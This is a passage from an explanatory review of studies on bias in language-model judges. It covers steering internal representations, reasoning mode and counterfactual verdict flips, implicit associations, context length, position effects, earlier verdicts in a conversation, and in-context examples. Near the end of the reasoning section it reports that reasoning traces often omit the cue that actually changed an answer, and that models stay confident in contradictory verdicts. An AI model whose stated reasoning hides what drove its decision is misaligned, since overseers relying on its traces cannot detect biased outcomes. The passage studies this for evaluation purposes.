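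Karvonen and Marks reduced the difference in interview rates by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a model processes a résumé, it encodes information about the applicant as patterns of numbers, and some directions in these patterns correspond to race and sex. They located those directions using a simple set of artificial examples and neutralised them while the model was running. The difference usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, with little loss in general ability. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it without the developer's help.

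## Reasoning before the verdict: does more thinking time reduce bias?

An employer who can't alter a model's internal calculations can often still choose whether it reasons before it answers. In reasoning mode, a model writes out a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before giving its verdict. Each token in the trace needs another pass through the model, so reasoning takes more time and computing power. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that reasoning multiplied the computation per verdict by 1.3 to 4.3 in small Qwen3 judges.

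Reasoning before the verdict could reduce bias or increase it. It gives the model room to list the evidence, check a calculation and set aside an irrelevant cue. But the model also builds on everything it has already written, so an unfounded assumption about women near the start can influence everything that follows.

### Comparing a model with itself

Many studies compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which mixes the effects of reasoning and different training. A better design uses the same model and only switches reasoning on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) does this with five frontier models, using the setting each developer provides. If a model has no such setting, researchers can insert an empty reasoning block into the prompt so the model goes straight to its answer.

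Even this design has a weakness, because a model trained to reason may behave oddly when its reasoning is switched off. In that condition, one of the models below refused to answer most questions about reoffending. Another way to compare the same model with and without reasoning is to ask it to "think step by step", but this usually produces much shorter reasoning than a model trained to reason would write.

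### Where reasoning helps

Li and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU exam questions and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average accuracy gap between answer positions from 8.0 points to about 3.5. With five solved examples in the prompt, reasoning cut the average gap from 14.5 points to 2.9. GPT-5.2's gap instead grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points when the examples included reasoning.

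Li and colleagues also switched on the full reasoning mode in two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve, and its accuracy fell, perhaps because it overthought easy questions. Tests of two models on questions with one right answer are too little evidence for Li and colleagues' claim that reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning on, changed its verdict on 47% of the nearly identical experiment plans in Tampered ML.

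Jayarao and colleagues tested judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, which pairs a better response with a worse one. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the benchmark's four parts from 79% to 90%. The smallest model scored below 50% on the difficult chat questions with or without reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for its lack of ability. The next table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict stayed the same when a cue changed.

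| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| One answer attributed to a named AI or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Writer's social group stated | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about the writer | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Consistency improved most on questions where the judge could work out the answer. The rate at which verdicts stayed the same after the answers swapped places rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning questions but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. Some of the improvement may be due to less noise, because the judges ran with some randomness and the study didn't measure how often their verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated.

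The last two rows compare the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the writer volunteers at an animal shelter, with the effect of stating the writer's social group. Most tests of prejudice lack this comparison. With reasoning off, the irrelevant sentence changed 10.8% of verdicts and stating the social group changed 12.2%. With reasoning on, the figures were 6.2% and 6.8%. Most of the apparent reaction to social groups may therefore be a reaction to any extra sentence. The shelter sentence is flattering, though, so it isn't a perfectly neutral control.

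A longer reasoning trace isn't always the best use of computing power. On safety questions, giving the 4-billion-parameter judge a written list of criteria raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning took more computation and raised it only to 87.7%.

### Hidden associations

Reasoning also lowers some measures of stereotyping. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test of associations that people don't openly express, which Bai and colleagues had adapted from psychology for language models. In one version, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must write "Ben" or "Julia" beside each. The score is

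association score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even division scores 0. The table shows average scores across 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs of each.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (off) and o3 (on) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
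| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step-by-step prompt | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude provides the best evidence of a benefit because its reasoning can be switched on and off within one model, while the OpenAI row compares two different models. Gemini's reasoning can also be switched on and off, but this made no significant difference. So the benefit depends on something besides whether a model produces a reasoning trace.

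A second experiment tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near bad things and good things respectively. The models had picked up these associations too, and reasoning did not significantly weaken them in any model. Apsel and Jones think this may be because reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training, which cover racial stereotypes but not these verb associations. The effect of reasoning was largest for the link between race and guilt, a widely condemned stereotype, and absent for skin tone, where words such as "dark" have many other uses.

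A model that recognises the test can also assign the names evenly without becoming fairer elsewhere. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that their scores may not predict real decisions. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) comes closer to practical use by having models write code for tasks where social bias could arise. Reasoning lowered the average bias rate from 0.64 to 0.40, although the balance of the models' preferences hardly changed.

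### New flips in decisions about people

The most direct test of decisions about individuals gave a much less favourable result. Pan and colleagues took up to 5,000 profiles each for predicting income, reoffending and credit default. They made two versions of each profile, identical except for the person's sex (income and credit) or race (reoffending, white or non-white) and any pronouns that had to change. Three models, each with about 32 billion parameters, answered yes or no at temperature zero, with reasoning on and with it off.

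These are Qwen3-32B's results for income. A pair counts as a flip if the man and the woman receive different answers.

| | Reasoning on: same answer | Reasoning on: different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off: same answer | 4,531 | 362 |
| Reasoning off: different answers | 75 | 32 |

With reasoning off, 107 of the 5,000 pairs flipped (2.1%). Turning reasoning on resolved 75 of those flips but created 362 new ones, raising the total to 394 (7.9%). The flip rate rose in all nine combinations of model and prediction.

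| Model | Prediction | Flips resolved | Flips created | Flip rate, off → on | Group disparity, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Income | 75 | 362 | 2.1% → 7.9% | 1.2 → 0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Reoffending | 143 | 344 | 2.9% → 6.9% | 1.0 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Credit | 23 | 105 | 0.5% → 2.1% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Income | 152 | 443 | 3.2% → 9.0% | 2.1 → 0.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Reoffending | 15 | 351 | 0.3% → 7.0% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
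| QwQ-32B | Credit | 121 | 595 | 2.5% → 12.0% | 2.1 → 2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Income | 77 | 646 | 2.0% → 13.3% | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reoffending | 4 | 179 | 0.3% → 12.5% | 0.3 → 3.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Credit | 10 | 483 | 0.2% → 9.7% | 0.0 → 1.4 |

Altogether, reasoning resolved 620 flips and created 3,508. Group disparity rose in four settings, fell in four and did not change in one. The two measures can diverge because flips in opposite directions cancel out in group disparity.

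However, the ratio of created to resolved flips exaggerates the harm. Nearly all pairs agreed before reasoning, so there were few flips to resolve and many chances to create new ones. Reasoning resolved 90% of the existing flips and created new ones in 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed. The rise in the overall flip rate, from 1.7% to 8.6%, is a fairer summary.

Some of the low flip rates with reasoning off are also misleading, because the models ignored the profiles and answered "no" almost every time. QwQ-32B predicted "no" for both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 reoffending profiles, and R1-Distill did the same for 4,971 of 4,995 credit profiles. Qwen3-32B is a better comparison because it often gave each answer, with reasoning on or off. Its flip rates still rose by factors of roughly 2.4 to 4.4 with reasoning on, so the effect is real but smaller than in the most dramatic rows.

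R1-Distill's reoffending figures are based on only 1,430 pairs, because it refused the other questions when it couldn't reason. A smaller repeat with Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned when asked to, produced 614 new flips and resolved 82. These models are all from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Would any change of wording do the same?

Changing "man" to "woman" changes a profile's wording as well as its meaning. A long reasoning trace could magnify any small difference, since one altered word can change the sentences that follow. Pan and colleagues point out that random sampling can't explain the flips, because the models ran at temperature zero, but sensitivity to trivial wording still could.

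The obvious control is to change something neutral, such as "a 40-year-old" to "aged 40", and subtract:

flips due to sex = flip rate when sex changes − flip rate when neutral wording changes

The main study and its appendices include no such control. If neutral rewording also flipped 7% of Qwen3-32B's income predictions, sex would account for only about one point of its 7.9% flip rate. The other flips would still be arbitrary, which matters to the people concerned, but they would not be evidence of prejudice.

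The direction of the flips is a partial substitute. Flips caused by trivial wording differences should favour each group about equally often. The new flips split roughly evenly in five of the nine settings, including all three for income. For example, R1-Distill predicted a high income only for the man in 337 pairs and only for the woman in 309, a difference that chance could easily produce. An even split doesn't prove that sex had no effect, since a model might favour men in some occupations and women in others.

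In the other four settings, the new flips lean too far toward one group for trivial wording to explain them all. Among its new flips on reoffending, QwQ-32B predicted a new offence only for the non-white version 269 times and only for the white version 82 times. The surplus of 187 is a rough minimum for the flips that race itself caused. R1-Distill leaned the same way, by 116 to 63. On credit, QwQ-32B predicted default more often for women and R1-Distill more often for men. Reasoning therefore created some discriminatory decisions, though probably far fewer than 3,508.

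The difference in tasks is the most likely reason that reasoning made the small Qwen3 judge more consistent and these models less so. On many RewardBench pairs, one answer is right and a model can work out which, so two slightly different prompts should lead to the same conclusion. But a few facts about someone's age, job and education don't settle whether that person earns more than $50,000. The model has to weigh evidence that points both ways, and a small change in the prompt can change its answer.

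### Does longer reasoning help more?

If deliberation corrected bias, more of it should correct more. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 business scenarios, five for each of six biases. These were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan), availability (overrating what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a version with the misleading cue and one without, and the models answered on a numbered scale. The score is

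bias = (average answer with the cue − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, an anchor that moves the average answer from 5 to 6.6 gives 0.16, about the average for anchoring in the study.

Kraishan asked for at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but the models did not use the budget as intended. The table shows how many tokens they used on average.

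| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude was really tested with increasing amounts of reasoning, and the size of its bias did not change reliably. GPT-5.1 effectively had reasoning either off or on. Its average bias, ignoring direction, was 0.243 with reasoning off and 0.299 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasoning could not be turned off in DeepSeek and Qwen, so their no-reasoning baselines came from related models.

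Across all four families, reasoning models were 0.031 more biased on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). Average scores were around 0.25 to 0.30, so the interval makes a large benefit unlikely on scenarios like these. Five scenarios are too few, however, to detect a modest improvement in a single bias such as framing. The results also may not hold for reasoning traces much longer than about 3,000 tokens.

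All seven models in the study shifted toward the anchor. On framing, they shifted in the opposite direction from people, which is still a bias because the wording changed their answers. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios. But the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and it fell just short of statistical significance.

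### Why two studies of stereotypes disagree

Two papers used the same benchmark, BBQ, and reached opposite conclusions. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) concluded that better reasoning reduces stereotyping. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) concluded that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias and often amplifies stereotypes. Both compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output, so neither result separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of that training.

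Much of the disagreement comes from how the question was asked. Wu and colleagues listed the three answer options, including "unknown", while Kabra and colleagues listed no options and told the model to write "Not in background" if the text didn't contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Ambiguous, ordinary | Ambiguous, reasoning | Clear, ordinary | Clear, reasoning |
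|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, no options listed | 15.8 | 42.5 | 77.8 | 76.0 |
| Age, options listed | 62 | 69 | 77 | 89 |
| All topics, options listed | 82 | 90 | 79 | 95 |

The ordinary model named a person most of the time when "unknown" wasn't a listed option, so the reasoning version had a lot of room to improve. Where the ordinary model already abstains well, reasoning can lower accuracy on ambiguous questions while raising it on clear ones, because the model tries harder to find an answer. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B was right on 98.7% of ambiguous questions and 89.7% of clear ones, while its reasoning counterpart was right on 91.7% and 95.4%. OpenAI's figures, which Wu and colleagues reproduce, show a similar trade-off. GPT-4o scored 97% on ambiguous questions and 72% on clear ones, while the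 reasoning model o3-mini scored 82% and 96%.

The two papers also measure different things. Kabra and colleagues count correct answers, so every abstention on an ambiguous question counts as correct. Wu and colleagues measure what share of the answers that named someone fitted the stereotype. That share can stay high while the number of stereotyped answers falls, as Tal and colleagues found with larger models in 2022.

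Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about what their score means. They define it for ambiguous questions as the share of answers that go against the stereotype, which makes a higher score better, but most of their discussion treats a higher score as worse. The score fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for Llama and rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-32B. By their definition, stereotyped answers fell from about 8% to 5% of all ambiguous questions for Llama and from about 5% to 2% for Qwen. If a higher score is worse, they fell from 10% to 5% for Llama and stayed near 2.5% for Qwen. Neither reading shows a clear increase in stereotyped answers, so this benchmark gives weak support to the claim that reasoning amplifies stereotypes.

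Kabra and colleagues' remedy has a similar complication. They trained ordinary models on reasoning traces about SQuAD-v2, a reading test unrelated to fairness. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the age questions.

| Version | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.8% | 77.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 12.9% | 81.2% |
| Trained on SQuAD-v2 answers only | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Trained on SQuAD-v2 reasoning and answers | 75.8% | 93.3% |

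Training on the answers alone produced most of the gain on ambiguous questions. SQuAD-v2 includes questions that its passages can't answer, so the model had probably learned to abstain. The reasoning traces mattered more for the clear questions, where the model trained only on answers abstained too readily or made other mistakes. Reasoning seems to have taught the model when to abstain, which is a narrower benefit than a general reduction in prejudice.

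*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the same five small models on BBQ with and without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Some models did better when asked to reason, and others did worse.

### Whether the trace reveals the bias

A visible reasoning trace might at least let someone catch a biased verdict. Rajwal and colleagues had Llama 3 70B label the five models' traces as biased or unbiased, then compared the labels with the models' answers. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. But they counted every wrong answer as biased, including "unknown" when the question could be answered, so the link between biased reasoning and stereotyped answers could be stronger than the measured correlations.

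Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each step of the reasoning for bias. On the age questions, wrong answers followed longer reasoning with more biased steps. Some correct answers also followed a biased step, because the model mentioned a stereotype and then rejected it. A search for offensive remarks would therefore flag some fair verdicts.

They then gave the ordinary models reasoning that had led to wrong answers, with and without the biased steps. On questions that Qwen2.5-32B had originally answered correctly, its accuracy was 16% with the full reasoning and 88% with the biased steps removed. The steps clearly influenced the answers, but this doesn't prove that the stereotypes in them caused the errors. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rated the steps, so it may have marked any step that contradicted that answer as biased.

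A reasoning trace without stereotypes doesn't guarantee an unbiased verdict either. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hint that had changed their answer.

Pan and colleagues analyzed reasoning traces without relying on what was openly stated in them. They cut each trace into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each part, for both versions of the profile. In pairs where reasoning created a flip, the two versions' probabilities of "yes" differed by 0.024 on average with reasoning off. As the trace went on, the model kept its original answer for one version and drifted away from it for the other, until the difference reached 0.835. By the end, the model was usually confident in both of its contradictory answers, so someone who saw only one of them could not have spotted the problem from the model's confidence.

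## Longer contexts: more evidence, and more that can sway the verdict

A reasoning trace is text that a model adds to its own context. Users and developers add much more, such as personnel files, search results, worked examples, earlier verdicts and notes about the user. Some judges accept about 2,000 tokens in one request, while others accept 128,000 or more. Whether longer contexts will make verdicts fairer depends on three separate questions: whether a larger window helps a judge at all, whether bias grows as the window fills, and whether earlier material in the context sways a later, unrelated verdict.

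### What a larger window adds

When a prompt is too long for a model's context window, software has to cut part of it, which is called truncation. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. The pairs came from automatic completion, chat, and edits to existing code. Six of the judges had small windows. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, on full and truncated prompts.

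| Judge | Window (tokens) | Completion: full | Completion: cut | Chat: full | Chat: cut | Edits: full | Edits: cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 2,048 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 29.7 | 16.3 | 36.2 | 25.7 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 4,096 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 22.1 | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| Prometheus 2 | 2,048 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 37.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| Skywork Critic | 4,096 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 33.8 | 25.2 |
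| PairRM | 2,048 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 52.6 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 3,000 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 47.2 | 42.9 |

Accuracy was lower on cut prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The strange 100% score probably arose because the developer had always chosen the second option in the completion data, so a judge that chose the second option whenever it couldn't tell the two apart would score perfectly.

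The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because the cut prompts are also the longest, and long code may be harder to judge even for a model that can read all of it. A better test would give one judge each prompt both whole and cut. Most of these judges also did worse than the best judge in the study on prompts that fitted, so the context window wasn't their only weakness.

Above all, the study measures accuracy, not impartiality, though the two overlap a little here. Scores as low as 18% on a choice between two options suggest that a verdict counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the options were swapped. Some of the fall may therefore come from judges relying more on position once part of the prompt was missing, but Mittal and colleagues don't report that part separately.

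Whether extra material improves a verdict also depends on the material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected long texts, such as research reports and scientific surveys, that experts had already judged. The texts averaged about 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 500 in most earlier tests of judges. Giving judges a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when they had to decide whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the right answer. A reference made no useful difference when they compared medical reviews for insight, and accuracy stayed near 50%.

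Adding more material to the prompt could even reduce accuracy. GPT-5.2 ranked the structure of scientific surveys correctly in 71.5% of comparisons when it had a list of criteria, but in only 15.5% when it also had a reference. Some of that drop may be technical, because prompts that combined texts, references and criteria sometimes exceeded a model's context window, and the study counted those failures as wrong verdicts.

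### Where the evidence sits

A model that can accept a long file may still use some parts of it better than others. Some earlier studies found that models overlooked material in the middle of the input, a pattern known as "lost in the middle", but others did not.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the studies disagreed because they had filled different shares of the window. They therefore measured

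relative length = tokens in the input / most tokens the model accepts

They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input filled between 6% and 100% of the model's window and consisted of irrelevant text with a short relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. In one passage, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The model had to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining both facts, and separately whether Julie is younger than Julian, which only requires finding the right sentence.

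When the input took up no more than about half the context window, the models did best if the passage came at the beginning or the end. With longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. When the window was full, the models used the passage better the closer it was to the end. This would explain the earlier disagreement, since tests that found neglect of the middle used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, and a test that found no such neglect used about 100,000.

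So filling the context window changes which part of a file gets too little weight, rather than simply increasing position bias. If the pattern carries over to judging, an applicant's strongest reference may be underweighted when it is in the middle of a moderately long file or at the front of a very long one.

The cause seems to be that models fail to find the evidence. When a model answered the simple question correctly, it also got the reasoning question right in 72% to 82% of cases, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the simple question wrong, which is about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. The fact's place in the input mattered much less once the model had found it. By contrast, the order of two answers swayed judges on Tampered ML even when they had found the decisive flaw.

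There seems to be no published test of bias in one model with two window sizes. The nearest comparison is between Llama 3 70B, which accepts about 8,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B, which accepts 128,000. A file of 8,000 tokens fills the older model's window but only about 6% of the newer one's. If bias depends on the share of the window filled, the larger window would help evidence at the front of that file but leave evidence in the middle at a disadvantage. But the two models also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of window size.

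All six models are open and were released by early 2025. The choice was partly due to cost, as Veseli and colleagues put the price of running their full set of tests on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000.

### Twenty documents, one answer

Li and colleagues tested more recent models on a similar task, alongside their multiple-choice experiment. Each prompt contained 20 documents and a question that only one of them answered. That document came first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. The models answered 500 questions in each of four languages, with reasoning mode off. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

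| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
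| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

As with multiple-choice questions, most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Averages hardly differ among the larger models, except for GPT-5.2's. The English gaps of two or three points are close to the smallest this test could detect, because even a model unaffected by position would show some difference between the best and worst of five runs.

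These gaps are small compared with earlier results. Li and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. Most of the newer models still did better with the document at the beginning or the end.

DeepSeek's two models had flatter results with reasoning turned on. The researchers looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned. In 38%, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had missed the most relevant document. The researchers could not explain the rest.

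A real file is probably harder than this test. The other 19 documents were picked at random from the same collection, whereas the papers in a personnel file or court case all concern the same people and events. The test also requires only finding a fact, while a judge has to weigh many facts against each other.

### Longer texts to judge

Chen, Dong and colleagues' study of long texts is closer to a judge's real work. They divided the items in each of six collections into four equal-sized groups by length and measured the accuracy of four judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) in each group.

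Accuracy generally fell with length for the chains of reasoning, the scientific surveys and one collection of research reports. In a second collection of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. It did not fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces, and it followed no clear pattern for medical reviews. Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. Long chains of reasoning often come from hard problems, and a judge may make mistakes because the problem is hard.

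Long texts make it easier for a judge to mistake coverage for quality. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

The judges' choices also depended heavily on the order of the answers. The table shows how often they picked the same position before and after two answers were swapped.

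| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% is too high to be due to chance alone. In both collections, Qwen3-32B was less consistent with reasoning on than off, although the medical collection contains only about 90 pairs.

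The study includes no short versions of the same texts, so it can't show that length caused these rates. The difficulty of the choices could also explain them. Judges flipped nearly as often on Mazur's lightly edited stories, where the two versions are hard to tell apart, and neither creative writing nor medical insight has an obvious right answer. Shi and colleagues also found little effect of prompt length on position bias. So there is no good evidence that longer texts alone increase a judge's position bias.

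### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Companies often have a model judge many items in one conversation because it costs less than starting a new one for each item. A model that has just rejected ten pieces of code then has those rejections in its context when it judges the eleventh. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether this history affects the next verdict.

The experiment used three yes-or-no questions: whether code is ready for use, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each had 21 test items, from clearly good to clearly bad. Twelve models judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly divided. The models gave ten verdicts in every condition, for about 84,000 calls in all. The score for each item is

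shift = P(target answer, after the history) − P(target answer, in a fresh conversation)

where the target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two.

The average shift was about five percentage points. This gives d = −0.17, where d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so shifts varied widely across items. Positive and negative shifts partly cancel, so the average understates the effect. Regardless of direction, verdicts on an item moved by an average of 17 points after a mostly "no" history and 11 points after a mostly "yes" one.

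The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Temkit suggests that "ready for use", the standard for code, is vaguer than the other two standards, and five outside reviewers did agree least about the code.

History had the largest effect where the judge was already unsure. To measure uncertainty, Temkit used the entropy of the verdicts in fresh conversations:

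H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of "yes" answers. If all ten verdicts agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly, H is 1. On items with high entropy, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 where the verdicts had all agreed. In percentage points the difference is larger still, at 13.5 against 4.1.

Fifty earlier turns shifted verdicts about as much as five did, and the experiment didn't test fewer than five. Results were more mixed in a follow-up that recorded the probability of "yes" directly for two small models on the code questions. GPT-4.1 Nano changed little between 5 and 50 turns, but Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" kept rising, by 4 points after mostly "no" answers and 13 points after mostly "yes" answers.

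### Does a judge follow its own pattern?

The direction of the shift is much less certain than its size. After mostly "no" answers, the average score was −11.3 points. According to the formula, this means the judges said "no" less often than in a fresh conversation, but Temkit's discussion describes the same score as a move towards "no".

If the discussion is right, judges repeated their own pattern, saying "no" about 17 points more often after a mostly "no" history than after a mostly "yes" one. If the formula is right, they tended slightly toward the opposite answer, saying "no" about 6 points less often. The follow-up supports the formula, at least for code, because both small models became more likely to approve an item after either history.

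The experiment does show that earlier judging changes later judging, even when the earlier verdicts are balanced. The evenly divided history produced a score of −10.1, almost the same as the mostly "no" history. Length alone doesn't explain this. When 50 questions about facts such as the capital of France replaced the earlier verdicts on code, the shift shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

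This also weakens the paper's conclusion that any five biased turns are enough to shift a model. Temkit put five "no" answers at the start, at the end or throughout an otherwise balanced 50-turn conversation, and the same two models shifted by 36 to 39 points wherever the five answers came. But a fully balanced conversation shifted them by 30 and 45 points on the same items, so the five extra "no" answers may have added nothing.

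Larger or newer models were only sometimes steadier. GPT-5.2's effect was half the size of GPT-4.1 Nano's (d = −0.17 against −0.34), but the two differ in generation as well as size. Among Anthropic's models, the effects were −0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and −0.17 for Opus 4.6, and these differences are within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger effect than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Pro's result is based on far fewer calls. Qwen3 4B shifted in the opposite direction from most others. About 7% of all replies were unusable, many of them from Opus 4.6. Under the least favourable assumption about what the unusable replies would have been, the overall effect nearly vanishes.

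The simplest remedy is to start a fresh conversation for every item, which removes the history but costs more. Temkit also recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", but the evidence for that is poor. When three small models judged whole batches in sequence, the shift was larger in the mixed batches (d = −0.46) than in batches sorted from good to bad (d = −0.07). "No" answers became steadily more common in the sorted batches, but a fair judge would show the same rise, since the items got worse.

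### Examples in the prompt

Developers often include worked examples to show a judge what they want, but this extra context can increase bias. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave models labelled examples in which one label always went with short texts and the other with long ones. In one task, the label recorded whether two sentences meant the same thing, which has nothing to do with length.

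The models learned the accidental pattern. Their accuracy fell on new texts whose length didn't match the examples for the correct label. The effect generally appeared at around 8 examples and usually grew stronger up to 32, the most tested. An average difference of about three words between the two groups of examples was enough to produce it. In OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the effect had no consistent relation to size.

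The effect of examples grew while the effect of earlier verdicts stayed flat. One plausible reason is that each new example strengthens the false link between length and label, whereas the earlier verdicts in Temkit's experiment were correct and contained no such link. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure, and the models here are small and old. If every example of a good essay happens to be long, a model judging essays may learn to reward length. The same mechanism can also correct a bias. When training had taught Llama 3 8B to link length with a label, 16 examples with the reverse pattern counteracted it.

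### Other people's opinions

Some systems have several models discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer, and a judge may see the whole discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 with and without the opinions of six named "people". These peers all supported the correct answer, all supported the same wrong one, or split evenly. The researchers fitted a model in which

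underlying score with opinions visible = underlying score without them + γd

where d is 1 if all the peers are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if all are wrong. A positive γ means that a judge rates an answer higher when correct peers accompany it and lower when wrong ones do.

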